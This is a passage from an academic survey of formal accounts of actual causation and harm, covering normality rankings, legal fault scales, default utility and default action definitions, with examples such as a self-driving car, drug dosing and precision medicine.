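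| It depends on duty: she had no duty | (0, 0, 0) ≻ (1, 0, 1) ≻ (1, 1, 0) | Cause | Not a cause |

Whether the omission is a cause depends only on whether (1, 1, 0) is at least as normal as (1, 0, 1), that is, whether watering the flowers is at least as normal as leaving them dry. Its grade as a cause depends on how (1, 1, 0) compares with (0, 0, 0). The weather is a cause in every row because everyone in this debate treats a cool day as more normal than a hot one. In a desert town, where hot weather is typical, (0, 0, 0) would rank below the actual situation, and the weather would not be a cause.

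Anyone who always ranks inaction as more normal than action must be able to tell the two apart, and Halpern and Hitchcock doubt that this is always possible. If a film hero survives poison gas by holding her breath, she could count as doing something or as merely not breathing. Anyone who ranks watering as normal as a cool day must accept that all the other neighbours, whom nobody asked to water, also caused the death.

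McGrath's position avoids both problems but needs an account of which expectations matter. Jonathan Livengood asked Halpern and Hitchcock about a neighbour who agrees to water the flowers but is known to be unreliable, so she ought to water them but nobody expects her to. If her record makes her failure normal, she could escape blame by cultivating a reputation for negligence. Halpern and Hitchcock guess that people would think her just as culpable but less of a cause, and would assign part of the causal responsibility to the homeowner for choosing her. The procedure gives an answer only after someone has decided whether her promise or her record determines the typical value.

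### A legal scale of fault as a ranking

The ranking can also come from an institution, such as the law. Suppose Anne negligently spills gasoline, and Bob throws a cigarette into it and starts a fire. In legal doctrine, as H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré describe it, Anne's act is a cause of the fire if Bob was merely careless. If he acted out of malice, the law does not count her act as a cause, because his deliberate act comes between her spill and the fire. Halpern and Hitchcock take the facts from a 1910 case against the Kentucky and Indiana Bridge and Railroad Company.

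Their model has six variables: Anne is negligent (AN), she spills gasoline (AS), Bob does not notice it (BC, for careless), he is malicious (BM), he throws the cigarette (BT), and there is a fire (F). The equations are

AS = AN

BT = max(BC, BM, 1 − AS)

F = min(AS, BT).

The term 1 − AS means that Bob throws his cigarette if there is no gasoline on the ground, when it does no harm.

Criminal law grades the state of mind behind an act, from reasonable conduct through negligence and recklessness to intention. Halpern and Hitchcock's second step allows comparisons between different people's departures only when there is a good reason, and they use this scale to make the comparison. They rank Bob's carelessness as the most typical of the three faults, followed by Anne's negligence and then Bob's malice.

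Suppose first that Bob was careless. If Anne had not been negligent, there would have been no gasoline and no fire, and Bob's carelessness would be the only fault. If Bob had not been careless, he would have seen the gasoline and kept hold of his cigarette, and Anne's negligence would be the only fault. Each of these witnesses has one fault fewer than the actual situation, so each is more normal and both events are causes. Carelessness is more typical than negligence, so the witness for Anne's negligence is the more normal of the two, and her negligence is the better cause.

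If Bob is now malicious, the witness for Anne's negligence leaves his malice in place, and the witness for his malice leaves her negligence in place. Malice is the least typical fault, so the witness for his malice is now more normal. Bob therefore becomes the better cause, and Anne's act moves from first place to second even though her conduct has not changed.

The ranking explains why the law's focus shifts from Anne to Bob when Bob is malicious, but not why the law then stops counting Anne as a cause at all. In the model she remains a cause, because a situation with malice alone is more normal than one with both malice and negligence. To reproduce the legal verdict, the model would need another rule, for example that only the best cause counts, but that rule would exclude Bob when he is merely careless.

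Grading handles remoteness in a similar way. In *Regina v. Faulkner* (1877), an Irish case, a lit match set fire to a cask of rum, the ship burned, the insurer Lloyd's lost a large sum, and a ruined insurance executive killed himself. His widow sued, and the court held that the negligent lighting of the match was not a cause of his death. In Halpern and Hitchcock's model, even the best witness for the match contains four unusual conditions: rum near the match, more flammable material near the rum, insurance with Lloyd's and an unstable executive. The best witness for the insurer's loss contains only the unstable executive, so the loss is a much better cause of the death. The match is still a cause, but its grade is low because the chain of events needed so many unusual conditions. A long chain of ordinary steps would not weaken a cause in the same way.

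### Building a ranking from its parts

Writing out a complete ranking by hand is impractical for anything larger than these examples. In their companion paper *Compact Representations of Extended Causal Models* (2012), Halpern and Hitchcock imagine a doctor who considers only five yes-or-no variables for a patient with a headache: stress, constricted blood vessels, aspirin, a head injury and the headache itself. These give 32 situations, which can be ranked in about 2.6 × 10³⁵ ways, even without ties or unranked pairs. Fifty variables give more than 10¹⁵ situations. If people judge causes with a normality ordering, they must store it in some shorter form.

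The shorter form comes from Bayesian networks, which represent probabilities compactly by recording how each variable depends on the few others that directly affect it. Halpern and Hitchcock replace the probabilities with levels of typicality, which need only be partly ordered. They give each variable a small table of levels and describe a situation by listing the levels its variables have in it. One situation is at least as normal as another if the levels in their lists can be paired off so that each level in the first is at least as high as its partner in the second.

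Two default rules shorten the work further. By the rule of Normal Causality, a variable that obeys its equation is typical and one that breaks it is atypical, unless somebody states an exception. By the rule of Minimality, levels that belong to different variables stay unranked unless somebody ranks them. For the forest fire it is then enough to write

FF = max(L, M)

L = 0 is more typical than L = 1

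M = 0 is more typical than M = 1.

The order of all eight situations follows, and it leaves some pairs unranked, such as a fire from lightning alone and a fire from arson alone. Someone who thinks arson is the greater departure, perhaps because it is a crime, can replace the last two lines with a single order, from most to least typical: M = 0, L = 0, L = 1, M = 1. The fire from lightning is then more normal than the fire from arson, regardless of which is more frequent.

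The printed rule needs one repair because it lets the same level serve as the partner of several others. With the order just given, M = 0 could be the partner of both M = 0 and L = 0, which would make a forest burning after a lightning strike exactly as normal as a forest where nothing happened. Pairing the levels one to one prevents this.

The compact form also shows when a ranking is incomplete. In the gasoline case, ranking the three faults is not enough to compare the two witnesses. One must also specify that avoiding negligence is at least as typical for Anne as noticing the gasoline is for Bob. With probabilities, this would follow from the ranking of the faults, because the chance that something does not happen is one minus the chance that it does. But the typicality of an event does not determine the typicality of its absence, so whoever proposes the ranking has to specify both.

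A prosecutor who blames a forest fire on a defendant's match can work through the ranking in the same piecemeal way, without asking the jury to compare eight situations. She argues that nobody could reasonably have foreseen lightning, that a statute banned fires in the forest at that time of year, and that such an act could be expected to start a fire. Each claim fills in part of a table, and the defence can attack each one separately.

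### What is objective and what one has to argue for

An obvious objection is that causation should not depend on what anyone thinks is normal. Halpern and Hitchcock list five forms of it: causation would become subjective, socially constructed, value-laden, context-dependent, and vague. They accept all five for actual causation but deny that this is a problem, because the equations stay objective. Actual causation is a more specialised notion that people use after the event, and it is easy to confuse with the objective structure the equations describe because English uses "cause" for both.

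Their defence depends on keeping the ranking out of the equations. The neighbour's water would have saved the flowers under every ranking in the table. Huber (2023), in *Causality, Counterfactuals, and Belief*, instead defines what would have happened in terms of normality. Roughly, a claim that B would have happened if A had is true if B holds in the most normal situations in which A holds, and in any others with A that are at least as normal as the actual situation. Huber means normality in a purely descriptive sense, so the facts about what would have happened do not depend on anybody's values. With Halpern and Hitchcock's broader notion of normality, his definition would make those facts depend on values, because they would depend partly on what people ought to do.

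Halpern and Hitchcock add that a ranking is open to rational criticism. A lawyer who claims that a defendant caused some loss has to give reasons for her choice of what was normal, as the prosecutor did. A norm such as "don't cause problems" is useless for ranking, because nobody can tell who broke it until they know who caused the problem. People who want no values in the ranking can treat a system's state at some starting time as its default and every later change as a departure.

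Many philosophers would still keep the ranking out of the definition of causation. John Stuart Mill thought that the real cause was the whole set of conditions, and that we have no right to single out one of them. On the more recent view of Lewis and others, every event that satisfies the definition is equally a cause, and practical interests only decide which one people mention. When people say that the match caused the fire, they leave out the oxygen, which on this view was just as much a cause. Halpern and Hitchcock agree that there is an objective structure and that people select from it. By their own account, the two views differ only about whether actual causation belongs to the structure or to the selection.

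This difference matters less than it seems for a verdict of harm. On both views, somebody who wants to blame the neighbour and not the Queen has to specify what was normal, because the equations don't. Halpern and Hitchcock's version has the practical advantage that the normality ordering is written down next to the equations, where others can dispute it. On the other view, people select the causes after applying the definition, and they may do so without giving reasons.

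### Replacing the ranking with probabilities

Beckers and Vennekens (2015), in *Combining Probabilistic, Causal, and Normative Reasoning in CP-logic*, accept that normality affects causal judgments but argue that an ordering is too crude to represent it. Their main example is a contest. You throw a ten-sided die, and if it lands on 1 you win a car. If not, you throw a hundred more times, and you win only if they all land higher than 1. Your first throw is a 1, so you win.

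The first throw surely caused the win. But a 1 is an atypical result, and if the first throw is not a 1 and you lose, a later throw must be a 1. Compared with what happened, each witness is therefore more typical on the first throw but less typical on a later one, so it is not at least as normal. The procedure excludes every witness, so it implies that the first throw was not a cause.

Halpern and Hitchcock could reply that all the throws use the same die, so there is a good reason to treat a 1 on the second throw as exactly as unusual as a 1 on the first. The situation in which you miss on the first throw and get a 1 on the second is then as normal as the actual one, so it counts as a witness. The grade is harder to defend, because it depends only on the best witness. Beckers and Vennekens put the probability of that situation at 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, which makes the first throw look like a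 minor cause. But there are a hundred ways to lose after missing on the first throw, and the chance that one of them happens is more than 99.99 per cent. Beckers and Vennekens conclude that one should add up all the witnesses.

Suppose instead that any first throw under 7 wins the car. Such a throw has a 60 per cent chance, so it is the typical result, and a witness has to replace it with a less typical one. Under the procedure, an event that is typical in this sense can never be a cause, which Beckers and Vennekens call "quite radical". They have a point, and for the same reason the procedure does not count the railway engineers' daily precaution as a cause.

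Events in the middle of a chain can also fail to count as causes. Beckers and Vennekens give an abstract example that can be read as a power cut. The mains supply fails when A = 1, which is rare. A generator starts whenever the mains supply fails (C = A), and the lights are on if either the generator or the mains supply is working (E = max(C, 1 − A)). During a power cut, the generator is plainly a cause of the lights being on. The witness is a power cut in which the generator does not start, and it is less normal than the actual situation because it violates the equation C = A. In a simple chain, one could restore normality by removing the power cut as well, but here the lights would then be on anyway, so there would be no witness.

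A referee raised a similar case with Halpern and Hitchcock, in which a dam holds in abnormally heavy rain and a town escapes a flood. They reply that what is typical for the dam may depend on the rain, so breaking would not be atypical in such a storm. This reply works for a dam under severe strain but is less convincing for a reliable generator that does what people installed it to do.

The alternative uses CP-logic (causal probabilistic logic), in which each causal law gives the probabilities of its possible effects. Ordinary probabilities describe what usually happens. A norm is a second probability in the same law that describes how often the effect would occur if people behaved as they should. If 70 per cent of people break a rule, the law gives rule-breaking an ordinary probability of 0.7 and a norm close to 0. Halpern and Hitchcock distinguish these two kinds of normality in their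 discussion but combine them in a single ordering.

The strength of a cause is the product of two probabilities. The first is the probability that the outcome would not have occurred if the cause had been removed, with some parts of the actual story held fixed. The second is the probability that the cause would have been absent. Where a norm exists, both are calculated from the norm instead of the frequency. For the 1 on the first throw, the strength is almost 1 × 0.9, or about 0.9. When any number under 7 wins, it is about 1 × 0.4 = 0.4. The typical result is still a cause, but a weaker one than the rare result.

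This approach has its own problems. An event is a cause whenever its strength is above zero, so many of the causes that the ordering excluded count as causes again, with tiny strengths. If there is one chance in a million that the Queen would water the gardener's plants, her failure to do so is a cause of strength 0.000001. Anyone who needs a yes or no, as a court does, has to choose a cut-off. Someone also has to choose the numbers for norms. Beckers and Vennekens ask only that the probability of breaking a rule be far below 1, and the strength changes with the number chosen. In the gasoline case it was enough to agree that malice is worse than negligence, but here someone would have to say how much worse.

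## Setting the baseline of harm: default utility and default action

A normality ordering helps determine what caused an outcome, but not whether the person could have expected a better one. Beckers and colleagues use the default utility for the second question and do not use a normality ordering. Their causal test is the modified Halpern-Pearl definition with the contrasts made explicit.

### The three conditions

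Each outcome o has a utility u(o) from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), and the default utility d is a point on the same scale. Suppose X = x happened and led to o. Then X = x harmed a person if the first two conditions below hold for some alternative x′, and it strictly harmed the person if all three hold for the same x′.

- H1. u(o) < d. The person ended up below the default.
- H2. X = x rather than X = x′ caused o rather than some better outcome o′, so that u(o) < u(o′).
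- H3. u(o) ≤ u(o″), where o″ is the outcome that x′ would really have led to. The alternative would not have turned out worse.

The outcomes in H2 and H3 can differ because for H2 we may hold other variables at their actual values, as we did with the fact that the cannonball did not kill Batman. For H3 we change only the act, and the equations determine the rest.

In the golf clubs case, let G be 1 if Batman gives Robin the clubs, and let O = G be the outcome, with a utility of 1 if Robin has clubs and 0 if he does not. Batman keeps them, so G = 0 and O = 0. Setting G to 1 gives O = 1, which satisfies H2 and H3. Robin had no reason to expect clubs, so d = 0, and H1 fails because the actual utility, 0, is not less than d. If Robin is the long-serving caddy, d = 1 and Batman strictly harms him. For a yes-or-no verdict, it is enough to know whether d exceeds the actual utility.

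Beckers and colleagues require a better alternative (H2) before an act counts as harm, because the default can be out of reach. Without this condition, any act that causes an outcome below the default would be harmful. Surgery that gives a dying patient a few more good years would then count as harm because it leaves her below full health, yet it did her no harm. They also discuss Barney, who has a painful disease and two pills. Both pills together cure him, Pill A alone cures him partly, and Pill B alone does nothing. He wrongly believes that Pill A alone is the full cure, so he takes it and skips Pill B. Taking Pill A caused an outcome below full health, but no alternative to taking it gives a better outcome, so H2 fails and Pill A did not harm him. Under the same definition, skipping Pill B did harm him.

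H2 also differs from some older accounts, because any better alternative in the model satisfies it. The Joker sprays tear gas in one of Batman's eyes. Otherwise he would have sprayed both, although he could also have left Batman alone. An account that considers only the closest alternative compares one sprayed eye with two and finds no harm. H2 is satisfied because the Joker could have left Batman alone. However, every unused chance to help someone also satisfies H2, and only H1 can then prevent a verdict of harm.

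### The self-driving car

An autonomous car detects a stationary car on the highway and will hit it within 8 seconds. The manufacturer's standard allows a driver 10 seconds to take control after an alert, so the software does not alert the driver, Bob. It steers into the safety fence, and Bob is hurt, but less badly than a collision would have hurt him. His utility is 1 with no injury, 0.5 after hitting the fence and 0 after hitting the stationary car.

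Let C be 1 if the stationary car is there, F be 1 if the software steers for the fence, FH be 1 if the car hits the fence and CH be 1 if it hits the stationary car. The equations are

F = C

FH = F

CH = min(C, 1 − FH),

and O is 0.5 if FH = 1, 0 if only CH = 1, and 1 if both are 0. In the actual context C = F = FH = 1, CH = 0 and O = 0.5.

Suppose first that d = 1. H1 holds because 0.5 < 1. H2 holds because, if F is set to 0 while CH is held at its actual value of 0, the car hits nothing and O = 1, so steering into the fence caused Bob's injury rather than no injury. H3 fails because, if F is set to 0 and nothing is held fixed, the car hits the stationary car and O = 0, which is worse than 0.5. The software therefore harmed Bob but did not strictly harm him, and the manufacturer can argue that the harm was justified.

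Bob disagrees because he thinks an alert would have let him swerve around the obstacle. He gives F a third value for alerting the driver, which leads to O = 1. That alternative satisfies H3, and the harm becomes strict.

| Options in the model | Default d | Harm | Strict harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing, steer into the fence | 1 | Yes | No |
| The same, plus an alert that would have worked | 1 | Yes | Yes |
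| The same, plus an alert that would have failed | 1 | Yes | No |
| Any of these | 0.5 or lower | No | No |

Beckers and colleagues trace the disagreement to the number of options in the model. But the manufacturer could accept the third option and still deny strict harm, by arguing that Bob would have needed the full 10 seconds and hit the car. Evidence about reaction times is relevant to that claim, but not to whether the manufacturer may leave the option out because its engineers never programmed it.

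The last row depends only on the argument that nobody with an obstacle eight seconds ahead can expect to escape unhurt. If so, H1 fails regardless of the alert and the reaction times. Bob could reply that a person who buys a self-driving car does expect to arrive uninjured.

Harm and strict harm rarely differ in this way. The outcome must have at least three values, and the alternative must actually lead to a worse outcome, yet lead to a better one when something is held fixed. H3 can also be met when the two outcomes are equally bad. Suppose a mother must choose which of her two children lives, and either outcome is equally bad for her. Choosing the first child meets H2 because, if we hold fixed that the first child lives and switch her choice, both children live. It meets H3 because the other choice would have been no worse. By symmetry, the other choice would also strictly harm her, so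 she cannot avoid strict harm.

### The rescue with a broken arm

A case from the philosopher Seana Shiffrin shows how the options and the default work together. Betty is drowning in a fast river, and Veronica pulls her out by the arm, breaking it. Shiffrin holds that the rescue harmed Betty, because Veronica could have saved her without breaking the arm.

If the model gives Veronica only two options, to pull Betty out by the arm or to leave her, Beckers and colleagues find no harm, since the only alternative is drowning. If the model adds a rescue that leaves the arm intact, the verdict depends on the default utility d. Veronica harmed Betty if d is the utility of being safe and unhurt, but not if d is the utility of drowning. Beckers and colleagues find the latter choice of d "quite defensible", because getting out alive was presumably all that mattered to Betty.

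The two-option model is open to challenge because the river case has the same form as the highway case, in that a small injury prevents a large one. The car model includes a variable for the collision, and we can add a similar variable to the river model. Let K be 1 if the river drowns Betty, which happens only if Veronica does not pull her out. K is actually 0. If we hold K at 0 and remove the rescue, Betty is alive with an unbroken arm. H2 then holds, so if the default d is being safe and unhurt, the rescue harmed her, though not strictly. McDonald's principle of Evident Mediation would require K, because the rescue affects Betty both through K and directly through her arm. The finding of no harm therefore depends on either leaving K out or setting the default no higher than being alive with a broken arm.

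### The burden on one number

In the situation that satisfied H2 for the car, a stationary car blocks the road and the software does nothing, yet no collision follows. A normality ordering of the kind that Halpern and Hitchcock use would rank this situation below what happened, since F and CH both violate their equations, and would discard it. Without an ordering, it counts like any other situation, so the default utility must also serve to exclude abnormal situations.

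The default utility d cannot by itself distinguish between acts that lead to the same outcome, because it is assigned to the outcome. Suppose a homeowner's flowers died. If the default is living flowers, both the neighbour and the Queen harmed her by not watering them; if it is dead flowers, neither did. No value of d separates the two, so counting only the neighbour's omission as harm still requires a normality ranking or a model that leaves out the Queen.

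Beckers and colleagues know of this kind of problem and set it aside. In their example, two soldiers await an officer's order on whether to shoot someone, and one of them is a spy who will do the opposite. Either way, one soldier shoots and the victim dies. Saying that the officer caused the death sounds right if the officer gives the order to shoot and much less right if the officer withholds it, although the structure is the same. Beckers and colleagues say that one could appeal to the normative difference between giving and withholding the order, but that the problem is a general one about causation, not harm.

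Beckers and colleagues also give no general method for choosing the default utility d, because they think many factors can bear on it. Reasonable people disagree about whether a doctor who ends the life of a patient in great pain harms her, and the definition represents this as a disagreement about the default. It does the same for a dispute between a family and a hospital over a tumour that an automated system missed. Beckers and colleagues see this flexibility as an advantage, but they say that anyone who applies the framework needs guidelines on what makes a default reasonable, and that they know of no discussion of the question.

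### A default action instead

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, start from the counterfactual comparative account but replace "what would otherwise have happened" with what would have happened under a chosen default action. This may be doing nothing, giving a placebo or following a clinical guideline. Call the actual act a, the circumstances x, the actual outcome y and the default action a₀. The harm is

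h(a, x, y) = Σ P(y* | a, x, y) × max(0, U(a₀, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)).

The sum runs over every outcome y* that the default action might have led to. P(y* | a, x, y) is the probability that it would have led to y* in this case, given everything that happened, and U measures how well off the person is. Because of the maximum with 0, cases in which the default would have been worse add nothing to the sum, so they don't offset cases in which it would have been better. The expected harm of an act, before its outcome is known, is the average of h over its possible outcomes.

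Richens and colleagues motivate this with a disease that kills half of the people who go untreated. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway, so 80 per cent survive (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8). Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills 20 per cent, so the survival rate is the same. Doctors still prefer Treatment 1 because it does less harm, which the formula reflects when the default action is no treatment. Nobody who dies after Treatment 1 would have lived without it, so its expected harm is 0. Of the 20 per cent whom Treatment 2 kills, half would have recovered untreated, so its expected harm is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1.

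The default action can change while the facts stay the same. Suppose a patient receives no treatment and dies, and Treatment 1 would have saved the patient with a probability of 0.6. If a doctor should have given Treatment 1, giving it is the default action and the harm is 0.6. If the person who did nothing was a passer-by with no duty of care, doing nothing is the default action and the harm is 0. The account can therefore distinguish the neighbour from the Queen, because watering the flowers is the default action only for the neighbour.

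Richens and colleagues also prove that expected benefit minus expected harm equals the gain in expected utility over the default action. This is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 for Treatment 2 and 0.3 − 0 = 0.3 for Treatment 1. An agent that maximises expected utility is therefore indifferent between the two, so Richens and colleagues subtract the harm, multiplied by the agent's harm aversion λ, from the utility. With any λ above 0, the agent prefers Treatment 1.

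In an illustration with the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, the default is a dose of zero. A λ of 100 lowers the best dose from 19.3 to 17.3 mg a day. Near the best dose, one can cut expected harm by 90 per cent while giving up only 2 per cent of the effect.

In a second example, an AI assistant manages an investment for a user, Alice, and the default action is to leave it alone. The assistant can multiply the stake by up to 20, make a trade that adds a guaranteed $10, or cancel the investment. An assistant that penalises variance never makes the trade, although the trade can only help Alice, and it cancels the investment if it is risk-averse enough. Its penalty includes market swings that it did not cause. An assistant that penalises harm multiplies the stake by 20 when λ, the weight on harm, is below about 12, and makes the trade at higher values. Richens and colleagues prove that for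 any objective computed only from acts, circumstances and outcomes, some change in the environment leads an agent optimising it to favour needlessly harmful acts, even if the agent retrains afterwards.

### Whether the default action can do harm

If an agent takes the default action, the formula compares the outcome with itself, so the harm is 0. In the 2022 version of their paper, Beckers and colleagues objected that doing what is "morally preferable" can still cause harm by accident. For example, a doctor prescribes a medicine, and the patient has a very rare allergic reaction that is far worse than the illness. The doctor clearly harmed the patient, but the obvious default action is to prescribe the medicine, so the harm is 0 under this account.

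Richens and colleagues reply that they claim only that no act is harmful compared with itself, which is trivially true, and not that the default action is harmless. Someone who wants to know what the medicine did to the patient should compare it with no treatment. In their model, a patient who dies of an allergy to Treatment 2 would have had a 0.5 probability of recovering untreated, so the harm is 0.5. The morally preferable act can also be harmful on their account. If Treatment 1 is unavailable, Treatment 2 may well be the right choice, but its expected harm compared with no treatment is still 0.1.

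In the 2024 version, Beckers and colleagues ask what makes an action a legitimate default and no longer speak of what is morally preferable. They say the notion of a default has little purpose if any action can serve as one. They add that Richens and colleagues set out to answer whether an agent's action caused harm but answered only whether it caused harm relative to a chosen default.

The reply shows that the account need not overlook the allergic patient. It also concedes that the choice of default depends on the question one asks, and Richens and colleagues have no general method for making that choice. Beckers and colleagues have none for choosing d either. The two accounts differ in what their defaults can express. A default level of well-being applies to victims of forest fires and allergies without requiring anyone to say what the fire should have done, while a default action can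 express that two people who affected the victim in the same way had different duties.

### The choice of causal paths

The formula is a but-for comparison, so it fails in cases of preemption. If Alice robs Bob of his golf clubs a moment before Eve would have, the formula gives a harm of 0, because Bob would have lost them even without Alice. Richens and colleagues allow a path-specific measure, which ignores an act's effects along chosen causal paths. If Alice's effect on Eve is ignored, Eve stays inactive in the comparison, so Bob keeps his clubs and the harm is 1. Beckers and colleagues object that a modeller can tailor the result by choosing the paths.

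Richens and colleagues discuss two cases with the same equations as the self-driving car case. In one, Alice steals $1 from Bob just before Eve can steal $2, which makes Eve's theft impossible. In the other, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who is too far away to stop her, shoots him so that he dies painlessly. Alice harms Bob in both cases if only the direct path counts, and in neither if all paths count. Richens and colleagues use the direct path for the theft and all paths for the shot, because Alice shot Bob to spare him the torture.

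They defend this freedom by noting that statisticians who measure a treatment's effect must also choose a comparison treatment and sometimes a set of paths, and that no definition of an effect settles these choices. This is true, but a statistician can report both figures, while a court deciding whether Alice harmed Bob needs one. And if Alice's reason for shooting determines which paths count, the amount of harm depends on her motive. This is odd, because a forest fire can also cause harm and has no motive.

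Beckers and colleagues do not need to make this choice, because H2 holds if any set of fixed variables gives a better outcome. Richens and colleagues object that this counts too many things as harm. In a case with the same form as the officer and the spy, a soldier is drowning, and his officer, who has a duty to help, does not swim out. One enemy sharpshooter would fire only if the officer tried to help, and another fires only if he does not. The second sharpshooter kills the soldier. If we hold fixed that the first sharpshooter did not fire, the soldier would have lived had the officer swum out, so the officer counts as having harmed him. H3 also holds, which makes the harm strict, because the soldier would have been no worse off if the officer had tried to help. But the soldier would have died whether or not the officer tried. Lowering d does not solve the problem, because the sharpshooter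 who shot the soldier would then not count as having harmed him either.

The accounts also disagree about harm through a third party. Suppose Eve plans to rob Robin but would not dare if he were holding a golf club. Batman, who knows nothing of this, keeps his clubs, and Eve robs Robin. If we take the natural default, in which Robin has no clubs and is not robbed, the default-utility account implies that Batman harmed Robin. Richens and colleagues think Batman again only failed to benefit Robin, since he had no duty to give the clubs away. Beckers and colleagues accept that Batman harmed Robin, because this time Robin lost more than a present, and in their view a judgment of harm carries no blame.

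The two accounts disagree in the opposite direction when someone else repays a theft. Suppose Alice steals from Bob's credit card and a colleague gives him the same amount. Bob ends where he started, so if d is set at that level, H1 fails and Alice did not harm him. Richens and colleagues hold that stealing is harmful regardless of who repays the victim. Raising d enough to count the theft as harm would imply that Bob had a right to expect more money than he began with.

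### Degrees, probabilities and groups

H1 and H2 give a yes or a no. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, turn them into an amount. For each alternative act and each outcome o′ that satisfy the causal test, they compute

max(0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o)),

and the harm is the largest of these amounts. It is the shortfall from the default, or from the best outcome that an alternative could have given if that is lower. A diner who leaves all the cash she has therefore does the waiter no harm, even if it falls short of the customary tip.

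They leave H3 out of the amount of harm because they think it rarely matters, but it matters in the car example. With d = 1 and two options, steering into the fence causes a harm of min(1, 1) − 0.5 = 0.5. Doing nothing would have caused a collision, with the fence as the only alternative, for a harm of min(1, 0.5) − 0 = 0.5. The two options tie, although the collision injures Bob far more severely. A strict version, which sets the harm to 0 when H3 fails, gives 0 for the fence and 0.5 for doing nothing. The original formula gives the same values if d = 0.5.

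When the context is uncertain, one can calculate an action's expected harm by multiplying the harm in each possible context by that context's probability and adding the results. The choice of default can change which action has the lower expected harm. Suppose medication keeps a patient stable, with a utility of 0.5, while surgery either cures her completely or, with a small probability p, kills her. If the default utility d is 1, medication has an expected harm of 0.5 × (1 − p), because it does worse than surgery only when surgery would have succeeded. Surgery has a lower expected harm of 0.5 × p. (Beckers and colleagues give 0.5 for medication and p for surgery, which treats full health as reachable in every case, but the order is the same.) If she has lived with the medication for years and d is 0.5, medication does her no harm and surgery still has an expected harm of 0.5 × p, so medication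 does less harm.

For the two treatments, Beckers and colleagues take being cured as the default and compare each treatment with all the other options. Treatment 2 kills 20 per cent of patients, so it harms 20 per cent, including those whom the disease would have killed. Treatment 1 also leaves 20 per cent of patients dead, and four-fifths of these would have lived on Treatment 2, so Treatment 1 harms 16 per cent. Richens and colleagues find the 16 per cent figure misleading, because every patient does at least as well on Treatment 1 as on no treatment. In medicine one would call Treatment 1 less effective for those patients, not harmful.

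Beckers and colleagues reply that if no treatment is the default action, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody, so not treating would be preferable to Treatment 2. That follows only if the doctor's only aim is to minimise harm. With the penalty that Richens and colleagues propose, Treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ and no treatment scores 0.5, so Treatment 2 scores higher if λ is below 3. The objection still has force, because Richens and colleagues use values of 10 and 100 for the drug dose and consider such large values appropriate in medicine. If the default is instead being cured, leaving everybody untreated harms 46 per cent of patients: the 50 per cent who die minus the 4 per cent whom neither treatment would have saved.

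A further complication is that people do not always take probabilities at face value. Suppose a driverless car has a one in a million chance of a fatal accident per trip at the speed limit and half that chance at 80 per cent of the limit. If death is bad enough, the slower car causes less expected harm, yet most people would buy the faster one. Beckers and colleagues therefore apply a weighting function to the probabilities, which can treat a tiny risk as 0 or exaggerate it. Many Americans exaggerated the risk of flying after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and drove instead, which led to more deaths. A function fitted to such behaviour describes people's choices without justifying them, and Beckers and colleagues leave it to the policymaker to weigh how people choose against how they should choose.

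A policy that harms 1,000 people in 100,000 seems worse if they all belong to one poor minority than if they are spread randomly across the population. Beckers and colleagues account for this by adding a penalty to the sum of individual harms if the average harm in some group exceeds the population average by more than a set margin. The groups are listed in advance, and a group can be a single person.

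They also apply the sum to Billy, a healthy man whose organs could save five dying patients. If everyone's default is to continue in their current state of health, they say, taking his organs harms him and leaving him alone harms nobody. The second claim holds only if the patients' "current state" includes dying of their illness. If it means staying alive, their deaths fall below the default, and since taking Billy's organs would have prevented those deaths, leaving him alone harms all five.

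Finally, the default can be a range. If guests at a child's birthday party usually bring a present worth between $15 and $20, a cheaper one harms the child, a more expensive one benefits her, and anything in between does neither. Richens and colleagues use a single baseline for both harm and benefit, so any gain over the default action is a benefit and any loss is a harm.

### Work from 2025 and 2026

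Later papers mostly adopt a baseline act. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) takes Beckers and colleagues as its example of a causal account of harm, but the measure it defines for an AI system's internal model has no default utility. The measure is the expected outcome had the system made another decision, given that a baseline decision led to a non-harmful outcome. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two actions directly, and the baseline is whichever one is put second. If the first is better on average, the harm rate is the share of individuals who do worse with it than they would have done with the second. The rate for Treatment 2 against no treatment is 0.1, the same figure that Richens and colleagues obtain.

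A debate in precision medicine, which tries to fit treatment to the individual patient, depends on similar choices. Philip Dawid and Stephen Senn defend the usual rule of treating whenever treatment raises the average chance of recovery. Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl want the probability of harm to weigh more than the probability of benefit. In a 2026 expansion of *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers and colleagues point out that Mueller and Pearl effectively take no treatment as the default action and that Mueller and Pearl's proposal is a special case of the rule of Richens and colleagues. The proposal gives the same limit on λ for Treatment 2, since a benefit of 0.4 exceeds (1 + λ) × 0.1 only if λ is below 3.

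*Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument* (2025) uses the existing standard of care as the baseline and contrasts this measure with "interventionist harm", Aaron Sarvet and Mats Stensrud's term for harm defined by utility in the whole population. Interventionist harm does not require knowing how the same patient would have fared under both treatments, which no trial can observe. Trials give only the survival rate for each treatment, and those rates put bounds on the probability of counterfactual harm.

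These bounds are wide for the two treatments. Half of patients survive untreated and 80 per cent survive on Treatment 2, so the share of patients whom it kills and who would otherwise have lived could be anything from 0 to 20 per cent. Richens and colleagues get 10 per cent by assuming that the allergy is independent of the ability to recover unaided. Treatment 1 has the same survival rates and therefore the same bounds. Showing that it harms nobody requires evidence that the patients it fails to cure fare exactly as they would have without it.

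## Which kind of norm should set the default, and which one people use

The accounts with a default utility and a default action both leave open how to choose the default. People who defend a choice usually call it normal, which may mean that it mostly happens, that a rule requires it, or that people locally count on it. A waiter who complains about a missing tip can be right under one of these meanings and wrong under another.

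### Three kinds of norm

A statistical norm is what usually happens. Halpern and Hitchcock take the normal value in this sense to be the mean or the mode (the most common value), or something close to it. A prescriptive norm is what ought to happen according to a moral, legal or institutional rule, and it can hold even where most people break it. Halpern and Hitchcock treat norms of proper functioning much like prescriptive norms. An engine ought to run in a certain way, and a broken engine falls short of that standard although it has done nothing wrong.

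A conventional norm is a practice that people in a group follow and expect one another to follow. If most of a café's customers happen to sit by the window, that is only a statistical norm, because they don't expect it of one another. A rule that everyone ignores is only a prescriptive norm. In *Norms in Actual Causation*, McDonald lists conventional norms among those that experimenters have found to affect causal judgments.

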